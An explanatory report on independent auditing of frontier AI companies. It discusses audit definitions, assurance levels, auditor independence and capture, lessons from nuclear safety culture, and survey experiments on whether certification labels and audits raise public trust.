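# Independent AI auditing, public trust in AI and safety culture within AI companies

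## The argument for independent audits and the terms it uses

An independent audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard, carried out by a qualified outside party. Accountants have long audited companies' financial statements in this way, and outside examiners now do similar work in factories, hospitals and laboratories. In recent years, some researchers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) needs independent audits too. They are concerned mainly with frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build general-purpose AI systems at or near the most capable level.

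Advocates argue that independent audits give the public good reason to trust AI companies and lead the companies' own staff and managers to take safety more seriously. These claims are usually made together, but one can be true without the other. An audit might reassure the public while changing nothing inside the company, or improve the work of a company that the public still distrusts. Safety is a third outcome, which depends on how much harm the company's products do. Evidence about public trust, staff behavior or safety is not evidence about the other two.

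### Audits, tests, reviews and inspections

The most careful definitions of AI auditing terms come from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by many authors at research institutes, universities and testing organisations. It uses "assessment" for any effort to establish the properties of an AI system or the company behind it. An assessment that measures or describes is an "evaluation", and one that checks whether a particular claim is true is a "verification". In an audit, which can involve both, a qualified party systematically examines records, technology and claims to assure others that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the standards that apply to it.

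A model test is much narrower than an audit. A tester gives an AI model a set of tasks, such as writing code that exploits a security hole, and records how well it does. The result holds for that version of the model, with those settings, on those tasks. An auditor may run the same test but also asks whether customers get the version that the tester saw, who in the company can overrule a bad result, and how well the company guards the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole company by one of its parts. For example, an assessor might correctly find that the flagship chatbot is well controlled but not examine a riskier experimental model running inside the company.

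In a compliance review, an outsider assesses whether a company follows its own rules. For frontier AI developers, these are usually set out in a safety framework, the company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given danger levels. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework in May 2025. Two of them, Anthropic and G42, had by then committed to commissioning outside reviews. Homewood, Williams and colleagues prefer the word "review" because the companies wrote these rules for themselves, and because "audit" generally implies a more formal process and a higher degree of assurance. They set aside whether following the framework would keep the risks acceptable. That question calls for a separate adequacy review, because a company can comply fully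 with a weak framework.

A government inspector works for the state and usually has legal power to enter premises, demand documents and order changes, whereas an auditor usually works under a contract with the company. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are both government bodies, but they test new models with the developers' agreement, so their work is closer to invited model testing than to inspection. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that giving any one institution all the power over AI oversight would also be risky. But they expect a purely private system to deteriorate into an empty formality unless public authorities set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors.

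An auditor is independent if it has no financial, personal or political ties that would give it a reason to slant the findings. A company's internal audit department is not independent, however conscientious its staff.

### Trust in the right places

Public trust is people's willingness to rely on a company or system they cannot check themselves. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) draws on research on technology to distinguish trust in a machine, which rests mainly on its competence and reliability, from trust in people and institutions, which also depends on their motives and integrity. Someone may be confident that a chatbot works and still doubt that its maker would admit to a dangerous fault.

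In her public talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the proper aim is trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused", rather than simply more trust. She gives the example of savers who trusted too much and handed their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Trust is well placed, in this sense, when it goes only to those who deserve it. By that measure, an audit that exposes an unsound company and destroys its reputation does as much good as one that vindicates a sound company. A rise in public confidence after an audit could therefore be good or bad, depending on whether that confidence is deserved.

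The Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that nobody can obtain trust directly, because the other party gives or withholds it. A company can offer evidence, but audits help people decide whom to trust only if they are done well enough to show who is trustworthy and who is not. The speaker adds that much recent auditing has created mistrust instead. Even a good audit doesn't remove the need for trust, since the public has to trust the auditor's word instead of the company's. In a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, the speaker points out that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete, and that the question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer.

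### Safety culture and its measurement

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) traces it to a 1986 report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, written after the Chernobyl reactor exploded that year. The group wanted a name for a human cause of the accident: people had known too little about the risks and had failed to act on what they knew. In 1992 the group blamed the accident on a "deficient safety culture", at the plant and throughout the Soviet bodies that designed, operated and regulated reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the term in 1989, after cases of unprofessional conduct and inattentive operators in American control rooms.

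The Commission's formal definition, from 2011, describes a nuclear safety culture as the "core values and behaviors" that arise when leaders and staff together commit to putting safety ahead of competing goals, to protect people and the environment. The mention of competing goals matters most, because almost everyone favours safety when it conflicts with nothing else they want. A company's safety culture is visible in what people do when safety could mean delaying a launch, missing a production target or losing a bonus.

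Values are hard to observe, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has warned against reducing culture to "the way we do things around here", since visible routines are only its surface. Researchers and regulators rely on three kinds of evidence. The cheapest is the staff survey, which asks employees, for example, whether their managers would thank or punish someone who stopped work over a safety concern. Surveys reach all staff and allow comparison over time. But staff may give the answer they think managers want, and surveys measure attitudes rather than actions.

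Behaviour is harder to fake, and the usual example is error reporting. According to the National Research Council, an American nuclear plant can log more than 100 problems in a day, most of them of little importance for safety. A long list can be a good sign, because operators report small faults more willingly when they expect the regulator to respond fairly, and staff can fix a fault once someone reports it. A falling count can therefore mean either that there are fewer faults or that operators are reporting fewer of them.

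That leaves accidents, the outcome everyone ultimately cares about. Serious accidents are rare, so an organisation can run for decades with a poor culture and a clean record. Before the tsunami of March 2011, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had a written commitment to safety culture, but it had also admitted to falsifying reports to its regulator in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998. Anyone who judged the company only by meltdowns would have seen nothing wrong until the 2011 disaster.

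### From audit to trust

The claim that audits lead to well-placed trust depends on a series of steps and fails if any one of them fails. First, the auditor must see what outsiders cannot, because AI developers keep much of the relevant information secret, some of it for good reasons such as users' privacy. In other industries, according to Avin and colleagues, the auditor examines the restricted material and then either vouches for the company's claims or publishes the information in anonymous or aggregated form. Auditors' access varies widely. With "black-box" access, an assessor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the reasoning text it writes before it answers, and "white-box" access adds everything else, including the weights. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessors of AI had only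 black-box access at the start of 2026.

The auditor also has to report honestly. The obvious threat to this is the auditee-pays arrangement, in which the audited company chooses and pays its own auditor. Homewood and colleagues note that reviewers want to keep large clients, and that small firms have even more reason to please a client, because one client may bring in much of their revenue. Reputation is a reason to be honest, since companies tend to seek out auditors whom others respect, but whether it outweighs the incentive to please clients is an empirical question.

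An honest audit report helps the public only if people hear about it and believe it. Homewood and colleagues list what a company might disclose after a review, ranging from nothing, to an acknowledgment that the review took place, to a detailed report with follow-up actions. They class the bare acknowledgment as "minimalist", and it doesn't tell the public what the review found. Avin and colleagues hold that auditing contributes to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has real consequences.

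The last step is the one that polls cannot test: belief has to track safety. For that, sound companies must pass more often than unsound ones, by a wide margin. A hypothetical example shows how wide. Take 100 companies, half of them sound and half unsound, and suppose that no outsider can tell which are which. A strict auditor passes 90% of the sound companies and 20% of the unsound ones, which makes 45 and 10. Of the 55 companies with a pass, 45 are sound:

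45 / (45 + 10) ≈ 82%

So a pass from the strict auditor raises the chance that a company is sound from 50% to about 82%. A lax auditor passes 95% of the sound companies and 80% of the unsound ones, or 47.5 and 40 on average:

47.5 / (47.5 + 40) ≈ 54%

A pass from the lax auditor is hardly any evidence that a company is sound. A pass multiplies the odds that a company is sound by the ratio of the auditor's pass rate for sound companies to its pass rate for unsound ones. That ratio is 4.5 for the strict auditor (90 to 20) and about 1.2 for the lax one (95 to 80). Yet the lax auditor gives more passes, 87.5 compared with 55, so it will produce more trust if the public takes every pass at face value. The public will then trust 40 unsound companies under the lax auditor, compared with 10 under the strict one.

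Now suppose that companies choose their own auditors, that sound companies hire the strict one and unsound companies the lax one, and that the public cannot tell the two auditors apart. Then 45 sound and 40 unsound companies hold a pass, and the chance that a company with a pass is sound drops to about 53%. The pass has lost nearly all its value, even though the strict auditor has done nothing wrong. This is largely why proposals for AI audits focus so much on who picks and pays the auditor, and on who checks the auditors.

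### From audit to culture

The second claim concerns the effect of audits on the company's own staff. This effect begins before the auditor arrives, when people who expect scrutiny prepare for it. Homewood and colleagues cite research from accounting and management in which employees who anticipated an audit improved their performance and became more accountable to colleagues and managers. For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest only that the prospect of outside review "may encourage" developers to build stronger safeguards earlier. Such preparation is a change in behaviour that may or may not last after the auditor leaves.

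The findings also have to reach people who can act on them. Like the public, directors, senior managers and employees on other projects often cannot see whether the teams responsible are following the safety framework. A reviewer who reports directly to the board bypasses the layers of management in between. Homewood and colleagues would also send the report to special bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, and a lightly redacted version to employees.

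An audit can also give more influence to employees who are already worried. Safety teams at AI companies may face pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a product ships on time, and close-knit teams are prone to talk themselves out of their doubts. Homewood and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about lapses they have kept from senior management. A manager can dismiss an objection more easily when it comes from one engineer than when it appears in an auditor's report to the board. If employees see that raising a concern leads to a correction rather than a reprimand, more of them should speak up.

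Finally, repetition is supposed to turn all this into habit. A team that has documented its safety decisions for five annual audits may go on doing so without thinking, and new recruits will learn it as the normal way to work. At this step conduct becomes culture in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's sense, but it is also the step with the least evidence for AI. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier AI company's safety and security culture. Without one, nobody could tell whether audits had improved that culture, and the argument had to rely on evidence from other industries.

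### The classic doubts

Doubts about auditing are older than the debate about AI. *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (Power, 1999) described the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, as medical, environmental, technology, teaching and many other audits joined financial ones. Michael Power, an accounting professor, traced this growth to political demands for accountability and control. If he is right, the popularity of audits is weak evidence that they work, because a minister or chief executive under pressure can meet those demands by ordering an audit, whatever it finds. Power worried that organisations would reshape their work into forms that auditors can easily check, and that shallow checks would reassure everyone involved. The London School of Economics, where he teaches, contrasts this expansion with auditing's older role as a neutral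 gathering and weighing of evidence. Critics have since pressed Power on how such effects persist and change. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) responds with a model of how the audit trail, the records an organisation keeps so that someone can check it, shapes the organisation itself.

Box-ticking is an everyday example of what Power worried about. According to Goodhart's Law, once a measure becomes a target, people work towards the measure and lose sight of what it stood for. Suppose an auditor checks that, before each release, a company held a "red-team" exercise, in which people attack a system to find its faults. A two-hour session with a friendly team would satisfy the rule. Vague rules make this worse. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, described its own risk thresholds as "speculative", and Homewood and colleagues warn that commitments loose enough to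 fit almost any conduct turn a review into box-ticking.

An audit can also tempt people to leave their own responsibilities to the auditor. Engineers who know that somebody else will check may check less themselves, and managers may treat the matter as closed after a pass. Homewood and colleagues describe the danger as a false sense of security, which can develop inside the company as well as outside it. The audit then makes staff less watchful than before, contrary to the claim that audits strengthen safety culture.

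Employees may censor themselves rather than confide in reviewers, a risk that Homewood and colleagues discuss at length. They may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Shared financial interests may also keep a group silent. In one study that Homewood and colleagues cite, people behaved dishonestly together when they shared in the reward, and a rising company valuation could act as such a reward. The law also gives companies a reason not to record hazards, because a document showing that managers knew of a hazard and did nothing can later help to prove negligence. Homewood and colleagues propose private interviews, anonymous reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Whether auditing reveals problems or leads people to hide them probably depends more on protections like these than on the audit itself.

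Capture is slower and harder to notice. An overseer is captured when it gradually adopts the interests and outlook of those it oversees, and the National Research Council found a clear case in Japan before 2011. The nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It lacked technical experts of its own, so it relied on retired and serving industry engineers to write the rules. Retired officials took jobs in industry (*amakudari*, "descent from heaven"), and industry experts moved into government posts (*amaagari*, "ascent to heaven"). A Japanese inquiry concluded that the regulators had let operators apply regulations voluntarily. This could happen without bribery because expertise was scarce and the same small circle of people supplied both the regulator and the industry. Frontier AI has a similar shortage, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many of the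 people qualified to audit the leading companies own shares in them.

### The fullest case for auditing AI

Brundage and colleagues designed much of their proposal with these objections in mind. They define frontier AI auditing as a rigorous check by outsiders of whether developers' safety and security claims are true and whether their systems and conduct meet the applicable standards. The auditors need "deep, secure access" to information that the companies do not publish. They would examine deliberate misuse, unintended system behavior, theft and other security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

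Their main reason is that developers have a conflict of interest when they judge whether their own products are safe enough to sell. Outside auditors are more sceptical, and those who work with several companies can spread good practices among them. They also argue that customers and investors could rely on one shared assessment instead of each attempting their own, and that insurers would have data with which to price the risk. Rival states are unlikely to open their laboratories to each other, but they might trust a neutral auditor to confirm that both are keeping an agreement.

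Because "audited" can mean many things, the authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support. The costs below are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditors work from | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to one system, some internal documents, the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
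| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, detailed safety documents, staff interviews, repeats of some of the company's own tests | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud, faults in areas they did not sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
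| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records from the computing hardware | Methods of evasion that the designers had never thought of |

In January 2026 the authors judged that AI assessments had reached AAL-1 at most, and that only a few very recent ones had done so. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought the two highest levels might be ready at some point in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

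At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, and the paper acknowledges that some other professions would not call such work an audit. Public trust in an audit depends first on the auditor seeing what outsiders cannot, and AAL-1 only partly meets that condition. A careful reader of an AAL-1 report would learn that a competent outsider spent some weeks on one system and found no glaring problems, but a member of the public who hears that the company "passed an audit" may assume much more. The paper therefore recommends that every report state its level and scope. It also recommends that a finding lapse when the system changes enough to undermine it.

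The authors borrow heavily from finance in their rules on independence. Lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company, nobody's fee should depend on the result, and audit firms should not sell consulting to the companies they audit. People who move between auditing and industry should wait out a cooling-off period. Some of this will be hard to apply. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but there are so few frontier AI developers that a specialised auditor could hardly stay under such a limit. The authors are firm that it is dangerous for companies to pay their own auditors. They mention payment by insurers, by a regulator-run fund or through an industry levy, but find too little evidence to choose between them. They ask for progress by the end of 2026.

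The proposal also has interested parties behind it. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that exists to make such audits universal. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage names its funders, among them an AI insurance business and several non-executive employees and former employees of frontier AI companies, and states that no donor provides a majority of the money. Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered the institute free use of their models. Brundage and his co-authors ask auditors for this kind of disclosure, but their own disclosure does not make them neutral judges of whether auditing works.

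To check the auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose a body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit corporation that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The AI version would set auditing standards, inspect the auditors' work, and fine auditors who fall short or withdraw their accreditation (formal recognition that they meet set standards). It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Government would have final approval of the standards, but the body would stand outside the civil service so that it could pay enough to compete with the industry for staff. To guard against capture, Brundage and colleagues would fund it from varied sources, let several governments appoint and remove board members, and reserve a significant share of the seats for people from outside both the AI and auditing industries.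 Creating the body requires legislation, which takes time, so until then they would rely on what they call "soft pressure" from customers, investors and insurers.

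## Survey experiments on whether audits raise trust in AI

Trust in AI companies is low. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of the US public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The figure for AI experts was 55%, so ignorance of the technology is unlikely to be the main reason for the public's distrust. Worldwide, fewer than half of respondents say they trust AI systems.

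Polls like these measure how much people trust AI companies, but they can't show whether an audit would change that trust. To find out, researchers run survey experiments in which they describe an AI system differently to different people, for example with and without a certificate, and compare the answers. Most of these experiments use certification labels or seals, like the marks on organic food, because few people would read an audit report. They therefore test how people react to hearing that a system passed, a much simpler message than most real audits would support.

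### Labels and seals

In one of the first such studies, from Switzerland, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*) interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 others, whose ages and genders matched the Swiss census. Each survey participant picked one low-stakes use of AI (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison) and one high-stakes use (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval), and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, a real certificate that a Swiss foundation developed for digital services. Auditors check a service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Participants then rated the same two systems again, after being told that each had earned the label.

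With the label, average trust in the high-stakes systems rose from 49.4 to 58.5, and in the low-stakes systems from 66.7 to 73.3. Willingness to use them rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points, respectively. These effects are small to medium by the usual statistical conventions. People still trusted the high-stakes systems with the label less than the low-stakes systems without it. The standard deviation of the change in high-stakes trust was 17.9 points, about twice the average change, so trust probably changed very little or even fell for many people.

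The survey's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. Everyone rated the same systems twice within about 15 minutes, and between the ratings the researchers introduced the label and asked how important its criteria were. Participants could easily guess that the second ratings were expected to be higher, and some of the nine-point rise may reflect that guess.

Eleven of the 12 interviewees understood the label's "security" criterion roughly as its designers meant it, but only two understood "fair user interaction" that way. Some interviewees noticed that the label did not cover the AI's accuracy, and worried that it could therefore lead to "blind trust". In the survey, 81% of participants preferred an AI system with a label, but only 55% agreed that this label addressed their concerns.

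A fairer test randomly assigns people to see the label or not. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments. Participants were asked to imagine applying for a job at a company where a fictional AI system, MyJob, decides whom to interview. They used seven-point scales to rate the system's competence ("cognitive trust"), its goodwill and integrity ("affective trust"), and their own intention to use such a system. The table shows how much higher the ratings were with a label than without one.

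| Experiment | Participants | Label | Competence | Goodwill and integrity | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, recruited through social media and messages, mostly in Germany | Simple | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 232, recruited in the same way | Simple | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| 2 | The same group | Listing seven principles of trustworthy AI | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 846, representative of the UK by age, gender and ethnicity | Listing the seven principles | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

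The simple label had about twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first, although the system was the same. Both experiments used convenience samples of young, well-educated people, and results from such samples can be erratic. The third experiment deserves the most weight because its sample was large and representative. Its effects on trust were between about 0.8 and 1 point on a 1-to-7 scale, equivalent to roughly 13 to 17 points out of 100, which is somewhat more than Scharowski and colleagues found. The third experiment also compared high-stakes systems for hiring and university admissions with low-stakes systems for recommending music and television series. The label worked about equally well for both, whereas the Swiss participants had responded more strongly when the stakes were high.

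The wording of the third experiment probably enlarged the effect. Participants in the label group read that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria from a European Commission expert group. The other participants read that their system "has not received a certification label". The difference between the groups therefore combines a reward for having a label with a penalty for lacking one. Real products seldom carry a notice saying they are uncertified.

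De Almeida and colleagues looked for that penalty by asking each participant to rate a second system that had no label. Participants who also saw a labelled system rated the unlabelled one as less competent than participants who saw no labels did. If real customers react the same way, a successful label will move trust from some companies to others as well as adding to the total, and a careful developer that has not yet been audited will lose trust.

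Not every study finds that labels work. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered online study in which seals generally had no effect on participants' trust in an AI system. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted verification of the system, but they had the most trouble understanding the seals that stood for it.

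These results may be compatible. Both the Swiss study and *Beyond Black Boxes* presented the label with a description of the independent experts behind it, and most participants may have accepted that those experts were honest and competent. If so, a label raises trust only as far as people already trust its issuer, and does little when they don't know the issuer or don't believe it.

### Who issues the verdict

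Conjoint experiments can measure how much a certificate's issuer matters compared with its other features. Participants judge several packages of features that researchers vary at random, which shows how much weight each feature carries. Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, ran two such experiments with 203 participants in Germany. The choice of certifying organisation had the largest effect on perceived trustworthiness. The frequency and criteria of certification had moderate effects, while self-certification and a code of conduct had hardly any. For high-risk uses, participants put more trust in a certificate for the AI application itself than in one for the company's development process or management system. People who want to audit whole organisations may therefore find that the public is more convinced by the narrower check.

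A larger survey experiment with 3,002 people, presented at a 2026 conference, had a similar result. It combined a conjoint design with a test of how people respond to information about audits. Respondents rewarded firms for performing AI audits, but valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one.

British consumers distinguished less between certifiers when each person saw only one kind. Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (2024), assigned each of 404 people, a representative British sample, to one of four certifiers. Participants read that the certifier would test AI systems against international standards, then rated how much they approved of it as the certifier for eight uses of AI, including allocating social housing, directing police patrols, reading medical scans and pricing insurance. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.79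 for the government, 4.47 for a non-governmental organisation, 4.19 for a commercial third party and 4.17 for the company's own declaration. The government's lead over the last two was statistically significant, but its lead over the non-governmental organisation was not. The government led the two for-profit options in health and public safety but not in social services or finance.

Certification by a commercial firm had nearly the same effect as the company's own word, which is a problem for proposals that rely on private audit firms, such as that of Brundage and colleagues. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference between the two, even though they had read an explanation. The study's design may also have contributed. The differences were larger in a pilot study in which each of 302 participants rated every kind of certifier, though the pilot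 also named real firms such as KPMG as examples. A conjoint experiment likewise lets people compare outside audits with self-audits. Outside experiments, people usually see one certificate at a time and may not ask whether the company wrote it.

The preference for government seems surprising given other evidence on trust. Blösser and Weihrauch chose Britain for their experiment because trust in government was lower there than elsewhere in Europe. They also cite a 2021 survey of 6,054 people in five countries, including Britain, in which people trusted universities most to develop and govern AI, and trusted governments and commercial organisations least. People may doubt their government in general and still prefer it to a private firm as a judge of medical software, perhaps because public agencies already regulate medicines and hospitals.

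For *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), which the UK government commissioned from Thinks Insight & Strategy, 35 people each attended two 90-minute focus groups, a week apart. "Assurance" here covers audits, tests and other ways of checking a system and communicating the result. Participants judged products by their brand, whether friends used them, how well made they looked and whether they had familiar marks of approval, and rarely weighed up evidence. They assumed that products had been tested and had little interest in the details, but they cared who did the testing and wanted a body with technical expertise and no profit to make from AI. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports a similar preference from interviews about AI labels. An unbiased third party was the most popular issuer, although one interviewee wanted users to do the certifying.

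For most people in the British focus groups, knowing that someone had certified a product was enough to build trust. Nobody needed assurance to trust face recognition for unlocking a phone, because the risk felt low. For self-driving cars, assurance was not enough, and many wanted to see other people use them first. Certificates may therefore raise trust most for products of moderate risk, and do less to ease fears about the most powerful AI systems, which are the main concern of people who call for frontier AI audits. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from 35 people and nobody asked them about frontier AI developers.

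### What election audits add

A label always means that a system passed its audit, so the label experiments don't show how the public would react to an audit that found faults. Research on American election audits comes closer to showing this. After an election, many states recheck a sample of the ballots and compare the result with the original count. These audits nearly always find some mistakes but confirm the winner. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence*, tested reactions to these audits in a pre-registered survey of 2,000 Americans.

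In the first experiment, one group read only that a Democrat had won a presidential election. A second group also read that an audit had left the outcome unchanged. Two more groups were also told how far the audit's total differed from the original count, which was 0.02% for one group and 1% for the other. Learning about the audit without a figure had no measurable effect on confidence. Adding a figure made people slightly more confident that the candidate with the most votes had won, and the 1% difference helped about as much as the 0.02% difference. Neither figure made people significantly more confident that the election was accurate and secure. All the information together explained less than 1% of the variation in people's answers.

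The second experiment was a conjoint study in which respondents chose which of two counties had the more reliable result. Posting the audit's results publicly raised confidence more than any other feature, and withholding them lowered it most. Checking 10% of the ballots inspired more confidence than checking 1%, and using an outside contractor inspired more than using state or local officials. Whether the audit found 0, 10 or 100 miscounted ballots had no consistent effect. Jaffe and colleagues conclude that how an audit is conducted matters much more than what it finds, so long as it doesn't uncover exceptionally large errors. *Trust in the Count*, a later version of the study that Loffredo, Jaffe and colleagues prepared for *Public Opinion Quarterly*, reaches the same conclusion.

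This should encourage AI developers who fear that publishing an auditor's criticisms would reduce public trust in them. It also suggests that merely acknowledging that a review took place would do little to raise trust. But the comparison is imperfect because an election audit answers one question that everybody understands, whether the right candidate won. Once voters know the answer, they can sensibly disregard a few miscounted ballots. An AI audit has no such simple result, so a reader who learns that auditors found eleven weaknesses in a company's safeguards can't easily tell whether they are minor or mean that the safeguards don't work.

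Republicans and independents strongly preferred outside contractors as auditors, while Democrats trusted them less. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this split to cues from political leaders. The parties agreed on most other features of audits. Trust in AI auditors could also split by party if politicians began to take sides over them.

Another experiment, reported in *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence*, used real audit data. Some people saw a graphic about one jurisdiction's audit and others saw one about recycling. The audit graphic increased the share of people who were confident in that jurisdiction's elections, whether it showed the process, the results or both. The effect seemed to be specific to the audited jurisdiction. An audit of one AI company may likewise not raise trust in others, and the drop in trust that de Almeida and colleagues found for unlabelled systems suggests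 that it could even lower trust in them.

### After the first impression

Nearly all of these AI experiments measure what people say about an imaginary product a few minutes after reading about an imaginary certificate. The participants had nothing to lose by trusting it, whereas investors who respond to audited accounts have their own money at stake. A survey can also make sure that everybody reads the description, but getting people to hear about an audit is one of the hardest steps in turning it into public trust. In real life, most people would probably never hear about it, and those who did might hear from the company's advertising, a newspaper or a critic who calls it a whitewash.

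The experiments also can't show what happens to trust when an audited company has a scandal. One study came slightly closer by letting people use the system they had rated. According to OwnYourAI's summary of *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 participants worked with an AI system that identifies bacterial infestation. Before using it, those with a certified system trusted it about 11% more than those with an uncertified one (3.53 compared with 3.19) and were slightly less watchful. After they used it, the system's actual reliability mattered most, and the certificate no longer directly affected trust. A certified system that worked badly disappointed people more because they had expected more of it, and that disappointment reduced their trust. The certificate's one lasting benefit was that people with an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it was certified.

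So an audit may help a company most with people who have never used its products. More than a billion people use AI, and many have their own view of how well chatbots work. But everyday use teaches them little about the dangers that frontier auditors look for, such as stolen model weights or a model helping with a cyberattack, so the public can't tell that a certificate is misleading on those points until something goes badly wrong.

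Companies can also lose trust by displaying a seal that people doubt. In an online experiment with 757 participants, *Why So Skeptical* found that scepticism towards website seals made consumers more mistrustful of the company behind the site and left them feeling less protected. Sceptics were more likely to conclude that the company was trying to manipulate them. A weak audit could therefore reduce trust in the company, at least among people who notice that the audit is weak.

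### Whether the trust is well placed

In the label experiments, more trust counts as success, but the systems were fictional, so there was no fact about whether they deserved that trust. A meaningless certificate would have raised trust just as much if participants believed the description of its issuer. In everyday life, people can misread real security symbols too. One focus group participant would not go on a website without a padlock symbol in the browser because she thought a site without one was not secure. The padlock indicates that the connection is encrypted, and a fraudulent shop can also have an encrypted connection.

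The economist Ben Edelman tested whether websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of such seals, were safer than sites without one. Using a separate dataset on website safety, he reported in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. The gap remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

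Edelman's explanation was adverse selection, which happens when people on one side of a market know something that the other side can't see, and an offer attracts mainly those with something to hide. A dubious site gains more from a trust seal than a well-known shop does, because the shop's customers already trust it. If the issuer checks applicants thoroughly, the dubious site has no reason to apply because it will fail. But TRUSTe gave out seals without much verification, so bad sites could get them as easily as good ones and had more to gain from them.

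A hypothetical example shows how this can turn a certificate into a warning. Take 100 companies again, half of them sound and half unsound, but now let them decide whether to apply for a label. Suppose that 10 of the 50 sound companies apply, since the rest already have a good name, and that 30 of the 50 unsound ones do. The lax auditor from the earlier example, with pass rates of 95% for sound companies and 80% for unsound ones, will on average give the label to 9.5 sound and 24 unsound companies:

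9.5 / (9.5 + 24) ≈ 28%

Only 28% of the companies with a label are sound, compared with about 61% of those without one (40.5 out of 66.5). If the same companies apply to the strict auditor, which passes 90% of sound applicants and 20% of unsound ones, nine sound and six unsound companies get the label. Then 60% of the companies with a label are sound, compared with 48% of the rest, so strict checking alone makes the label informative again. Compulsory audits would remove the problem of who applies, but they would not help much if the auditor remained lax.

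The Digital Trust Label in the Swiss study is voluntary, as most AI certificates have been, so adverse selection is a real possibility. The penalty that de Almeida and colleagues found for unlabelled systems could reduce this problem or worsen it, because it gives sound companies more reason to apply but also gives unsound companies more reason to look for a lenient issuer. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily customers can tell a demanding label from an undemanding one, and the evidence suggests this may be difficult. The interviewees in Switzerland warned that too many labels would confuse people, and the participants in Britain gave nearly the same approval to a commercial certifier as to a company's own declaration.

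Economists call a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad a "market for lemons", after the slang for a defective car. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) created a small one for AI in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. Participants did tasks such as judging whether a hotel review was fake. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were lemons. One group had no information about the individual systems. Another saw each system's accuracy score but not the quality of its data, which affected how well it would handle new cases. The researchers also varied the share of lemons and, in one condition with many lemons, showed participants both accuracy and data quality.

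Because Erlei and colleagues knew which systems were good, they could check whether people trusted the right ones. Without information, participants used the AI systems too little when low-quality systems ("lemons") were rare and too much when they were common. With the accuracy scores, participants avoided most of the lemons and made better decisions. The gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though it shrank when lemons dominated the market. The scores changed which systems people relied on but not how often they relied on AI, so a survey that asked only how much people trusted AI could have missed the improvement.

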